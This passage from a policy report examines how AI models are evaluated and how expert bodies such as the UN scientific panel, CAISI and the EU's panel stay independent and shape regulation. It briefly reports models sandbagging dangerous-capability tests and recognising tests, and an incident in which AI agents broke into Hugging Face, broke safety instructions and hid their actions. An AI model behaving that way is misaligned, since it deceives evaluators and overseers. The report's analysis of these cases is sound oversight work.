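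Hsu and Arnesen's tests made models look worse than they were in use, whereas an obvious test would have made Fable 5.2 look better, so a regulator can't correct for the problem by adding or subtracting a fixed amount. A model might also deliberately underperform on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic raised this possibility in its 2026 risk report and admitted that models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers can detect.

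More realistic tests help for a while. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) points out that stronger models detect smaller inconsistencies, so a setting that looked real to one generation may look artificial to the next. Comparing test results with real use is a better check, but it requires usage records that the developer holds, and it can't be done before the model is in use. A regulator should ask for this comparison to check the Astra result at the start of this section.

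### Test questions and real work

Even a new, secret test that a model takes at full strength may have little to do with the work people want done. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on Epoch's indexes, which combine many benchmarks. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. An official who used mathematics scores to choose a model for writing government software would have picked Astra over a model that scored higher in software engineering.

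The gap between examinations and jobs is wider. In 2025 leading models correctly answered about 85 per cent of a set of PhD-level science questions but succeeded in fewer than 40 per cent of simulated customer-service tasks (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, 2025). Both figures are out of date, but part of the reason for the gap remains. An examination question contains everything needed to answer it and has one right answer, while a customer may leave out the order number and want something the company does not offer. In the 2026 edition of their annual report, Bengio and colleagues warned that tests before release could not be expected to find faults that may appear only in real use, such as relying on outdated information.

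A test can also be too hard to show how useful a model is. Astra solved only two of Epoch's 68 Erdős problems, but it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. The low score applies to those problems and that budget, and is not proof that AI cannot do original mathematics.

### Two proposals for shared methods

If each institute designs its own tests, officials can't easily tell whether a difference in scores is due to the models or the testing methods. Paskov and colleagues proposed that the EU create a taskforce of independent researchers to write and update standards for evaluations. They chose the EU because it was then the only jurisdiction whose law required developers to evaluate their models.

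The standards would cover internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. A result is reproducible if someone else gets it again using the same data, code and conditions. A test is portable if other organisations can run it on their own equipment without rebuilding it. Evaluators would have to state how many times they ran a test, show that the questions had not leaked, describe how they drew out the model's abilities, and record how the test setting differed from the real world. These requirements would catch much bad work. One researcher found, for example, that ten runs of the same science test gave noticeably different results.

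Paskov and colleagues also warned that rigid standards could do harm. If the EU had fixed a token limit in law in 2024, evaluators might still be using it on models that need far more tokens. They therefore wanted a permanent taskforce instead of a finished document, and suggested two possible hosts under the AI Act, the Scientific Panel of Independent Experts and the Advisory Forum. The forum can set up standing subgroups and includes European standards organisations, but the panel seems the better choice because the Act already gives it the duty to help develop evaluation methods.

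A year earlier, *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had proposed a larger body of developers and outside evaluators from many countries. The paper focused more on who should run each test than on how to run it. It listed six known outside evaluators as of September 2023, and the evaluators working with the leading developers seemed to concentrate on extreme dangers and neglect wider harm to economies and societies. The consortium would set priorities, assign evaluations, accredit evaluators and help them share what they learned.

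A consortium would also simplify communication. If five developers, ten evaluators and ten regulators each had to deal with every organisation in the other two groups, there would be 200 separate relationships. If they all went through a consortium, there would be 25. But as with shared tests, a mistake by the consortium would affect everyone.

Governments and companies have since taken up parts of both ideas. UK AISI's free software makes tests more portable, and the international network of testing institutes works on common methods, though its members are public bodies, not developers. The US standards institute NIST has created tests for agent hijacking, in which an outsider takes control of an AI agent, and the OECD has published indicators of AI capabilities. But Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that systematic tests of agents' reliability were still limited and not standardised.

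Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*. Such an agreement would have been a small version of the consortium. In September, more than 20 countries asked UN members to explore creating an international institution to govern AI. At the same General Assembly, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI. A consortium that only coordinated tests would be far more modest than a world regulator, but it would need American developers to take part, and the White House has already shown it can influence who tests their models.

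### How quickly findings age

A valid finding still goes out of date. If the measured ability doubles every *d* months, it has doubled *a*/*d* times by the time the finding is *a* months old, so the finding understates it by a factor of 2^(*a*/*d*).

If *d* is four months, a one-year-old report is three doublings behind, or a factor of eight. A five-year-old report is 15 doublings behind, or a factor of about 33,000.

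Four months is close to the doubling time researchers measured in 2025. One common measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half its attempts. Bengio and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the best time horizon on a set of software and reasoning tasks had risen from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. On average, it doubled every 4.4 months or less.

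The next table applies the formula to four ways of reporting. It gives the error just before a new report replaces the old one, assuming each report was up to date when it appeared.

| Way of reporting | Age of the finding | Behind by, if ability doubles every 4 months | If it doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test at each release, with a new model every two months | 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
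| Quarterly updates | 3 months | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| Annual report | 12 months | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Five-year study | 60 months | About 33,000 times | About 180 times |

Reports are never fully up to date when they appear, because writing and checking them takes time. The October 2025 update included test scores from August. If capabilities double every four months, a two-month delay leaves a report behind by a factor of 1.4 at publication.

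The calculation assumes five years of steady growth, which is a big assumption. Growth could slow if data or computing power ran short, or speed up if AI did more of the research. The figure of 33,000 therefore illustrates the effect of compounding and is not a forecast. The formula also does not suit scores with a maximum. FrontierMath Tier 4 started at about 5 per cent, so its best score could double only four times before approaching 100. The score nearly tripled between January and June 2026, then rose by about ten points over the summer, when hardly any problems were left to solve. Delay would still have misled readers. A minister who read in July 2025 that AI could solve one in 20 of these problems would have been badly misinformed by June 2026, when the best model solved almost nine in ten.

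A doubled score does not mean doubled risk. If a dangerous hacking job takes an expert 40 hours and the fictional model Larch has a time horizon of five hours, doubling the horizon to ten may add little danger, because the job is still far too long for Larch. Two more doublings would bring the job within reach, and the risk may then rise sharply. The reliability needed also depends on the user. A thief who can keep trying may accept a 50 per cent success rate, but a hospital could not use software that failed half the time. The danger may not grow at all if defenders use the same model to find and repair weaknesses first.

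### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* shows how an annual publication handles this. Its first edition came out in January 2025, when reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were new and nobody was sure how much they would matter. Nine months later, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl described them as "background infrastructure" that millions of people used daily. In those nine months, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from over 100 fields, rose from about 5 to about 25 per cent.

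Some of the changes bore directly on safety. Leading models could now write a working attack at the first attempt for almost 30 per cent of known software vulnerabilities, up from under 10 per cent. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all released models with extra protections because they could not rule out that the models would help someone make a dangerous weapon. A policymaker who had only the January edition would not have known about these developments.

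Bengio and his colleagues responded with Key Updates, shorter reports on one part of the subject. The first, on capabilities and their implications for risk, appeared on 15 October 2025. The second, on risk management and technical safeguards, followed on 25 November, according to PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025). The next full edition came out on 3 February 2026, as PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) announced. Readers waited nine months for the first update and then got three publications in under four months. A steadier schedule would have served them better, but this was still a large improvement on a single yearly volume.

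Sarma and colleagues went further in 2026, arguing that if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s, "annual assessments will be too slow to inform decisions". They wanted a system that could detect sudden jumps as well as extrapolate trends by tracking several indicators in real time, including time horizons, scores on private tests and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They compared this to quantitative finance.

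Their claim is conditional, and they don't endorse a particular date for transformative AI. Frequent monitoring would waste some money if progress is slow, but if progress is fast, a government that relies on annual reports could miss the months in which it still has a choice. The money seems worth spending, given that Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in 14 months.

### Publishing at two speeds

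Faster reports are often shallower and contain more mistakes. In July 2025 Epoch tested Grok 4 in a hurry on Tier 4 of the FrontierMath benchmark. Eight of the 48 problems ran into network errors or timeouts, and Epoch scored these as they stood, which usually meant marking them wrong. Grok 4 scored 2 per cent, but it would have scored about 8 per cent if it could have solved three of those eight. With more time Epoch could have rerun them, as it later did for other models. The full audit of FrontierMath's questions came 19 months after the benchmark's launch, so a rapid bulletin could not have included it.

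Nor can a body gather the safety report's 100 or more experts to weigh conflicting studies every time a developer releases a model.

An evaluation body can answer this objection by publishing at two speeds. Statistical offices already release an early estimate of economic growth within weeks and revise it as better data come in, and most users understand that the first figure is provisional. A testing institute could publish a few pages within days of a test, giving the model version, the conditions and the known flaws. An annual assessment would then confirm, correct or withdraw those findings. The UN's scientific panel has made a start, with an annual report in July 2026 (L'Express' *Rapport de l'ONU sur l'IA* gives the date) and another on AI agents that September, about two months after the break-in at Hugging Face.

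This works only if people notice the corrections. peralice published an experiment with Fable 5.2 two days after the model's release and described the model as "Very, Very Paranoid" in the title. After a reader commented, peralice changed the title and explained why at the top of the post. A government body would find such a correction more embarrassing than a blogger does, and a minister may already have quoted the first version of its finding in a speech. The body could make corrections easier to find by keeping every version of a finding on one public page, with the latest at the top.

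Some subjects also need faster reporting than others. A new hacking ability can matter within days, so the NCSC needed to hear about Zero Energy before any panel had discussed it. Effects on jobs and productivity take longer to appear, and researchers then need time to collect the data. A careful annual report on these effects may be fast enough, and a monthly one would mostly record noise.

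## Independence from companies and governments

Independence is a body's freedom to reach and publish conclusions that powerful people would dislike. A testing institute can publish a finding within days only if nobody outside it can hold the finding back. Independence has five parts, and anyone who wanted to soften a report on Larch, the fictional frontier model, could do so by weakening any of them.

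| Part of independence | How an outsider could soften the report |
|---|---|
| Appointment | Choose experts who already think models like Larch are safe |
| Money | Threaten next year's budget |
| Agenda | Have the body study something else this year |
| Publication | Rewrite the summary or keep the report secret |
| Evidence | Hand over only the reassuring test results |

A body can be independent in some of these respects but not others. The US Office of Technology Assessment had an evenly divided board, which stopped either party from steering its studies, but the majority in Congress controlled its funding. METR chose its own staff and published conclusions less reassuring than those in Anthropic's own report, but Anthropic supplied much of the evidence and decided how much of it readers could see.

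### How the UN chose and paid for its panel

The UN General Assembly founded the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They summarise existing research in a yearly report and can add shorter briefs on subjects they choose. Their mandate excludes military AI.

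The UN invited applications in autumn 2025 and received more than 2,600 from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. Three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN's digital office. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

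These rules make it hard for any one government to pack the panel. But they gave Guterres considerable influence, because the Assembly received 40 names for 40 seats. The United States objected to "the nontransparent way" the panel was chosen, the Inquirer reported, and said it would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. Ukraine raised a possible conflict of interest involving an expert nominated by Russia, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The American complaint about transparency has some merit, because there were about 65 applicants for each seat, and general criteria such as expertise and regional balance do not explain why one was chosen over the others.

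Some members of the UN's AI panel work for technology companies. Malay Mail's *UN assembles first global AI panel, tapping Maria Ressa and Yoshua Bengio* (2026) named a senior director at Google DeepMind and a research scientist at a Microsoft laboratory. Tony Oweke, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, counted four members whose main jobs were at big American technology companies. The limit of two members per affiliation stops one company from dominating the panel but does not limit the industry's total. The other 36 members could outvote these four, but the four might still be able to keep a finding out if the panel includes only what nearly everyone accepts.

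The panel's funding is less secure than its membership. The founding resolution required Guterres to provide staff "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions, which have to be public. When Guterres presented his list of members, a journalist reminded him that the UN was close to running out of money. He replied that he was sure he would find funds, according to a United Nations transcript. In its July 2026 preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) thanked the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private foundation. According to the secretariat's note, the panel could not have done its work without them.

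The panel is much freer in what it publishes. Its members have each promised not to take instructions from any government or other source, and the UN does not review or approve their findings. The people who help with drafting answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University only on administration. According to Oweke, governments had been wary of letting the UN's digital office run the secretariat because UN agencies compete for mandates and donations. The office does coordinate the secretariat, but ITU and UNESCO also supply staff.

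The panel also chose an awkward subject for its first brief, released on 21 September 2026: the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents that OpenAI was testing. According to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel concluded that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. A panel that depended heavily on the goodwill of American technology companies would probably have picked another topic. However, one brief on a famous incident is limited evidence, because nobody outside the panel knows which subjects it considered and dropped.

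Governments also have power over the panel's future, because the Assembly may decide in 2027, roughly halfway through the members' three years of service, whether to continue the panel's terms of reference. Members who want the panel to survive have a reason not to offend too many countries before then.

### The criticism from Umeå

A week after the preliminary report came out, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden published a critique, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum et al., 2026). They objected that readers could not check whether the panel was independent, though they did not accuse anyone of capturing it. The panel had named its donors but had not disclosed the amounts they gave, the conditions attached, or the split between money and help in kind. It had also published no declarations of its members' interests.

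The founding resolution requires members to disclose their conflicts of interest for as long as they serve, but it has no provision for making the disclosures public. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency keeps a searchable database of each expert's declaration, the World Health Organization discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has a standing committee review declarations in confidence. They recommended the European model. Adopting it would take the UN very little extra work, because candidates already had to declare their interests before they were appointed. Some members would lose some privacy, but that seems reasonable for people who advise 193 governments.

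Their complaint about consensus is harder to resolve. The panel says its task is to document both agreement and disagreement among scientists, but its preliminary report presents a broad consensus, with a note that no member has to endorse every point. Maria Ressa, a journalist who co-chairs the panel, defended this as caution, telling reporters that the panel had required broad scientific agreement before including a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026).

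This kind of caution can mislead. Suppose 30 of the 40 members think models like Larch could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and ten disagree. A strict consensus report would leave the subject out, and a minister might take the omission to mean that the risk is low. Most ministers would rather know how the experts were split, and why.

Tucker and colleagues also pointed out that the panel had warned against developers assessing their own systems and then relied heavily on developers' test scores. Some of this reliance is unavoidable, because a panel that refused all evidence controlled by developers would have little to say about frontier models. However, a panel could state whether the evidence for each finding came from a developer, an independent tester or both.

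The critics disagree about whose agenda the panel followed. Tucker and colleagues thought it gave too much space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk, which are the research interests of some of its best-known members. McNeil (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* that the panel's assumptions matched the UN's long-standing enthusiasm for spreading AI to more countries. The preliminary report has sections on languages, human rights, children and jobs as well as on losing control of AI, so neither description fits all of it. The panel could answer both criticisms by explaining how it chose and ranked its topics, which Tucker and colleagues had asked it to do.

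One of the five critics, Virginia Dignum, had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, so she is unlikely to have opposed the idea itself. The article discloses her role in a sentence at the end.

### The conflict-of-interest report of September 2026

Four days after the panel published its brief on OpenAI's agents, the British news outlet Byline Times reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, the AI companies it was assessing. The UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest, according to the headline of Ahmed (2026), *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*.

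A tie to a company's investor is weaker than a job at the company. For example, a professor's institute might receive grants from a philanthropist who also owns shares in Larch's developer. The professor earns nothing from the developer and may strongly criticise it, but still has a reason to stay on good terms with someone who profits when Larch sells. The grants could also encourage the professor to emphasise AI's dangers, since some donors invest in AI companies because they worry about AI and may prefer to fund researchers who share that worry. Readers who know about the tie can look for either bias.

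The UN's acknowledgement does not prove that anyone changed a finding. Under the founding resolution, experts are expected to have conflicts and are asked to disclose them. But the UN had told the public that having experts serve in a personal capacity and disclose conflicts would help keep the panel impartial, before a newspaper drew attention to the ties. In July, Tucker and colleagues had asked for a standing committee that could make members step aside from subjects in which they had an interest. With such a committee, the UN could have shown how it dealt with each conflict, as well as admitting that conflicts existed.

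### Government approval of climate reports

The IPCC, the UN body that assesses climate science, involves governments much more closely. Scientists write a long report from peer-reviewed research, and representatives of 195 governments then approve a shorter summary for policymakers line by line. A government that has accepted every line finds it awkward to dispute the science later. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) credits this process with bringing the findings directly into national and international policy.

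Government approval takes time and may make the IPCC's reports less candid. A full cycle takes five to seven years, and Oweke notes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more political. Critics have accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise. Governments cannot rewrite the underlying science, but most politicians read only the summary, which governments must approve.

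Countries argued about this model when they negotiated the AI panel. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in the panel's administration and more say in choosing experts, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. Oweke had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, so he may be more sympathetic to their side. Developing and richer countries both wanted to limit technology companies' involvement. They could not agree on detailed working rules and passed a vague resolution instead, which is one reason the panel's procedures were still unclear a year later.

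A group based at Oxford suggested a compromise in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025). The committee would have 15 to 20 experts with no current ties to companies or governments, and a council of 40 countries would approve the experts and the final report. Any country could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would take a two-thirds vote.

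| Assessment | What governments can do to the text | Time between reports |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC (climate) | Approve the summary line by line | 5 to 7 years |
| IPBES (biodiversity) | Approve the summary, usually in less detail | About 3 years |
| Oxford proposal for AI | Add footnotes, or amend by a two-thirds vote | 1 year |
| International AI Safety Report | Comment through national representatives | 1 year |
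| UN panel on AI | Nothing | 1 year |

Changing the text would take two-thirds of the 40 votes, or 27, so no single country could alter a sentence about its own companies, and any 14 could block a change. The drawback is that the final report would need the same majority, so 14 countries could also stop it altogether. Morse and colleagues partly dealt with this by letting the smaller working groups publish preliminary reports without waiting for the council.

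Line-by-line approval by governments would be too slow for a report on frontier models, whose abilities may double several times in a year. It might work for slower-moving questions, such as how AI affects employment in poor countries, where a government's agreement matters more than publishing a few months sooner.

### Carnegie's proposal for two assessments

Pouget and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in 2024, thought no single body could be fast, technically deep and acceptable to every government, so they proposed two. The UN would produce a broad assessment of AI's risks and benefits every several years, with governments closely involved. A separate group of independent scientists would report at least once a year, only on the risks of advanced AI. Governments might endorse the list of questions this group studied but would have no control over its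 findings.

The independent report needed a permanent host, and Pouget and colleagues compared three candidates.

- The network of government testing institutes had close knowledge of the models. But governments paid for it, and few countries belonged to it.
- The OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had long experience of yearly technical reports but needed the consent of 38 member governments.
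- The International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, scored highest for independence. Its funding often came project by project, however, so it was also the candidate most likely to run short of money.

The UN set up a scientist-led panel whose yearly report does not need government approval, which is close to what Pouget and colleagues had advised against. They had feared that such a panel would lack both the technical depth of a specialised report and the political acceptance that comes from involving governments. The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues has continued, so there are now two quick assessments written by scientists but no slower one that governments have negotiated and accepted.

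The safety report and the UN panel are also less separate than Carnegie wanted, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second. This makes it easy to share knowledge, and Pouget and colleagues thought some overlap among the scientists would help. But a government that distrusts Bengio's judgement has to discount both reports, and one that trusts him may count the same opinion twice. The UN panel's other 39 members reduce the problem, since they come from dozens of countries and many disciplines. If the panel published its members' disagreements, readers could see how far the others differ from Bengio.

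The first, interim version of the safety report is an example of how to publish a disagreement. The British government set the procedures for it and gave Bengio full editorial control. Ireland's representative thought the tone "excessively negative" and said so in a short dissent published with the report. The dissent did no visible harm to the report, and readers learned something useful about the debate from it.

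### CAISI and the White House

A national government can have a great deal of control over its own testers. In April 2026 Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director of CAISI, the US testing centre. The White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST, CAISI's parent institute, filled in as acting director.

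The centre also became less transparent. In May the Commerce Department deleted, without explanation, a section of its website about agreements to test models from xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. By August, members of Congress were asking why. In November the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), relies on two unnamed former officials who feared repercussions for current staff. The White House did not answer specific questions about the arrangement.

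An informal arrangement, such as a request made in conversation, is harder to oversee than a formal one because it leaves much less to examine. If the president signed an order moving the centre into the White House, Congress could read the order, hold a hearing and ask who had approved each report.

Burns's appointment deserved scrutiny because he would have judged the products of a company that had recently employed him. The usual remedy is for the appointee to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about the former employer. Removing him after four days protected the centre from one possible bias, but it also gave the next director reason to think that the job depended on the president's opinion of particular companies.

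Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Even a body that takes no money from companies can lose its independence from them if its government interferes on their behalf.

Others thought that working closer to President Trump could bring the centre prominence and perhaps more funding. The centre's record partly supports this view, because distance from the White House had not made it influential. It appears to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the administration imposed export controls on them in June, and Fall had reportedly been briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the decision resulted from a struggle among advisers and business leaders who had influence with the president. The centre was a small office with a $10 million budget, several levels below the president,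 and its findings could be ignored even if they were correct.

Britain's experience suggests that an institute can have access to the head of government and still publish its findings. UK AISI has kept publishing since it moved into the prime minister's department, including Zero Energy results that were bad news for anyone running a computer network. The comparison is limited because none of the leading developers is British, which gives British ministers less reason to hide unflattering results. But the administration chose to keep CAISI silent, and moving the centre closer to the president did not require that.

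### Company money in universities

Many AI researchers at universities depend on companies, even though universities seem freer from this sort of political control. Oweke writes that industry funds so much AI research that it shifts the field towards commercial uses and away from studying AI's effects on society.

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021), the best-known count of such ties, examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading universities in the United States and Canada. Many professors disclosed too little for their funding to be traced, but more than half of the rest had received money from large technology companies. The sample is small and covers rich universities near the centre of the industry, so the proportion may well be lower elsewhere.

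A count of ties like this one cannot show influence, because a professor may take a company's grant and then publish a paper that embarrasses it. To find out whether money changes conclusions, a researcher would have to compare the findings of funded and unfunded academics who studied the same question. Suppose 100 teams study whether Larch is safe for hospitals. Of the 40 with company money, 30 call it safe (75 per cent), compared with 30 of the other 60 (50 per cent). The 25-point gap is suspicious, but the company may have chosen to fund people who already liked its products. Following the same academics from before their first grant to after it would be more convincing, because each person's conclusions could be compared with their own earlier ones.

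A company's money can also affect which questions researchers ask, even if it changes nobody's answers, and neither method would detect this. If a company pays for 50 doctoral students to make models faster, and nobody pays for one to study how models mislead patients, every paper may be honest and the public will still know too little about the risk to patients.

Researchers who work directly for a company face the more obvious risk of losing their jobs over their research. Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the Gender Shades audit of face-analysis software, left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She said Google had fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Oweke cites accusations that technology companies suppress unwelcome research as a reason to doubt whether the UN panel can stay independent of them. A tenured professor is much better protected,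 since a company can end a grant but not a professor's job.

### Comparing the safeguards

Disclosure is the cheapest safeguard and the easiest to introduce. It helps readers decide how far to trust a finding, but it does not make the finding any better. If almost every expert declares an interest, say 38 of 40 members, readers learn little from the list unless it shows how large each interest is and which subjects it touches. Tucker and colleagues therefore wanted amounts, conditions and rules on stepping aside, as well as names.

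Fixed terms protect people from dismissal if the law allows removal only for misconduct or incapacity, and such terms would have helped Burns. But a member who hopes for a second term may try to please whoever grants it. Morse and colleagues proposed renewable two-year terms, which would put an expert up for renewal after only two annual reports. A single term of five or six years would remove that pressure, though the body would lose good people just as they became most experienced.

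Mixed funding protects the body as a whole from the loss of any one donor. If a panel costs $4 million a year and one government pays $2.4 million of it, that government can close the panel by withdrawing. If 20 donors pay $200,000 each, losing one means cutting a post or two. Tucker and colleagues also wanted donors to pay into a common pool, so that nobody could say a country had bought a particular chapter. But 20 donors are much more work to find and keep than one, and they might all want to avoid the same subject. Mixed funding works best when the donors' interests differ, as those of a government, a charity and a university usually do.

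A right to publish protects a testing institute's findings. A law could require the institute to release its conclusions within 30 days of a test, except for details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret. The law could also require a minister who wanted to withhold the conclusions to explain why in writing to Congress or Parliament. Developers might share less with such an institute, but they would have less reason to worry if the right covered only conclusions and the confidential evidence stayed private, as it did in METR's work with Anthropic.

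Which safeguard a body should seek first depends on what it already has. The UN panel can publish what it likes and its members have fixed terms, so it would gain most from published declarations of interest and pooled funding. CAISI would gain little from either because it depends on one government, whose interests are already known. It needs a director whom the White House cannot dismiss within a week and a legal duty to publish its staff's findings.

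## How findings reach regulation

A legal duty to publish would give Congress and the public access to CAISI's findings, but it would not require anyone to act on them. The findings' effect depends on the link between those who test models and those who make or enforce rules. Suppose a testing institute finds that Larch, the fictional frontier model, raises amateurs' success at a dangerous laboratory task by 20 percentage points. Six kinds of link are possible, listed here from weakest to strongest.

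| Link | What can follow from the finding | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone can read it | UK AISI's results on Zero Energy |
| Private advice | A minister hears it before deciding | CAISI's briefings for officials |
| Duty to respond | The minister must answer it publicly by a set date | Britain's Climate Change Committee |
| Formal alert | A regulator can open an inquiry into Larch | The EU's scientific panel |
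| Power to revise thresholds | The law begins to cover models like Larch | The European Commission |
| Power to stop a release | Larch stays off the market | The US commerce secretary, under bills now before Congress |

Publishing findings can be enough when readers are able to protect themselves. The Zero Energy results were useful without any new law because the NCSC issued advice alongside them and companies could strengthen their networks. But publication helps much less when only the developer can remove the danger. In September 2026, organisations including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute raised this problem in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They argued that voluntary transparency would "continue to fall short" without binding federal standards, and called for mandatory independent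 audits.

Private advice to a minister can include classified or commercially sensitive details that an institute could never publish, but outsiders cannot tell whether the minister followed the advice.

A duty to respond is common in other fields. Under Britain's Climate Change Act, an independent committee reports to Parliament every year on the country's progress in cutting emissions, and ministers must reply by mid-October. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board investigates crashes but cannot make rules. The transportation secretary must answer each recommendation the board sends within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. A minister can meet such a duty with an evasive letter, but legislators can then quote it. The British and US governments have no such duty to respond to findings from UK AISI or CAISI, and adding one would cost almost nothing.

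### Experiments on officials and research

Three studies measured how far research changes what officials do when nothing obliges them to use it. None of them concerned AI.

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira, Rao and Santini, 2021) reports experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued large studies more than small ones, and changed their beliefs in response to the findings. In another, the researchers told a random selection of mayors about reminder letters for taxpayers, a cheap measure that earlier studies had found effective. Hearing about the research made a municipality 10 percentage points more likely to adopt the letters.

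*Lawmakers' use of scientific evidence can be improved* (Crowley and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment in the US Congress that randomly assigned 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers either to a programme that brought the two groups together or to a comparison group. The programme covered child and family policy, and its researchers learned to answer the questions that congressional staff were asking. Offices in the programme came to value research more as a way of understanding issues, and they introduced about 23 per cent more bills that used research evidence. Most bills never become law, so this increase does not show that policy changed.

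The third study is less encouraging. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed 30 American cities that had run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their letters and other messages to residents. Although the cities had tested the changes on their own residents, with expert help, they adopted the tested version in only 27 per cent of cases. The strength of the evidence did little to predict which changes they adopted. The most important factor was whether the city already sent the message being tested. Cities adopted the new wording 67 per cent of the time when they did, against 12 per cent when the trial had required a new message. An office that already sends a yearly letter can use the better version next year, whereas starting a new letter requires finding staff and money.

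The percentages probably don't carry over to AI, though nobody has tested this. A reminder letter costs little, brings in revenue and has no lobby against it, and a mayor can order one without asking a legislature. A rule that delayed a frontier model would cost a rich company a lot of money and need the agreement of many people. But a credible warning of mass deaths might influence a minister more than a study of tax letters influences a mayor.

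The explanation for the cities' behaviour is more likely to apply, because it concerns how offices work and has little to do with letters. If it does, an institute that improves its tests should not expect governments to use them more. It would do better to tie its findings to decisions that officials already have to make, such as California's yearly review of the definitions in SB 53. The trial in Congress is also a reason to keep in regular touch with the staff who draft bills. Both are arguments for permanent bodies, since an ad hoc commission has usually disbanded before the next scheduled decision.

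### The EU's scientific panel and its alerts

The EU has the most developed legal route from an expert's suspicion to a regulator's inquiry. On 1 June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 experts, according to its announcement *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). They serve in a personal capacity for 24-month terms that the Commission can renew, and no more than three may come from any one country. Most work at universities. The Commission publishes their declarations of interest, according to its *AI Scientific Panel* page, which the critics from Umeå wanted the UN to do. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, is also a member.

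The panel's strongest instrument is the qualified alert, a formal warning about a particular general-purpose model. The European Commission's *Article 90*, part of the AI Act, lets the panel issue one if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a concrete, identifiable risk at Union level or meets the conditions in Article 51 for a model with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Article 51 presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's figure. If Larch were unusually capable despite being trained with less computing power than that, an alert on the second ground could still bring it under the heavier duties.

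The members then vote, and an alert needs a simple majority of the panel's members, according to the implementing regulation reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts*. That means 31 of the 60 must agree, however many take part. If 15 members were travelling or abstained, 31 of the remaining 45 would have to agree, which is more than two-thirds. The regulation's preamble, also reproduced by Springlex (2025), justifies this requirement by the possible consequences for the developer. The rule protects companies from the suspicions of a few people, but dangers often come to light when a few specialists see something their colleagues cannot judge. An expert in biological weapons, for example, might have to persuade many members from other fields.

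If the vote succeeds, the members send a written alert to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The alert must name a contact at the developer and set out the facts and the panel's reasons. It can also include evidence that the panel gathered on its own initiative. The AI Office can use any of its powers of investigation once it has informed a board of member states' representatives.

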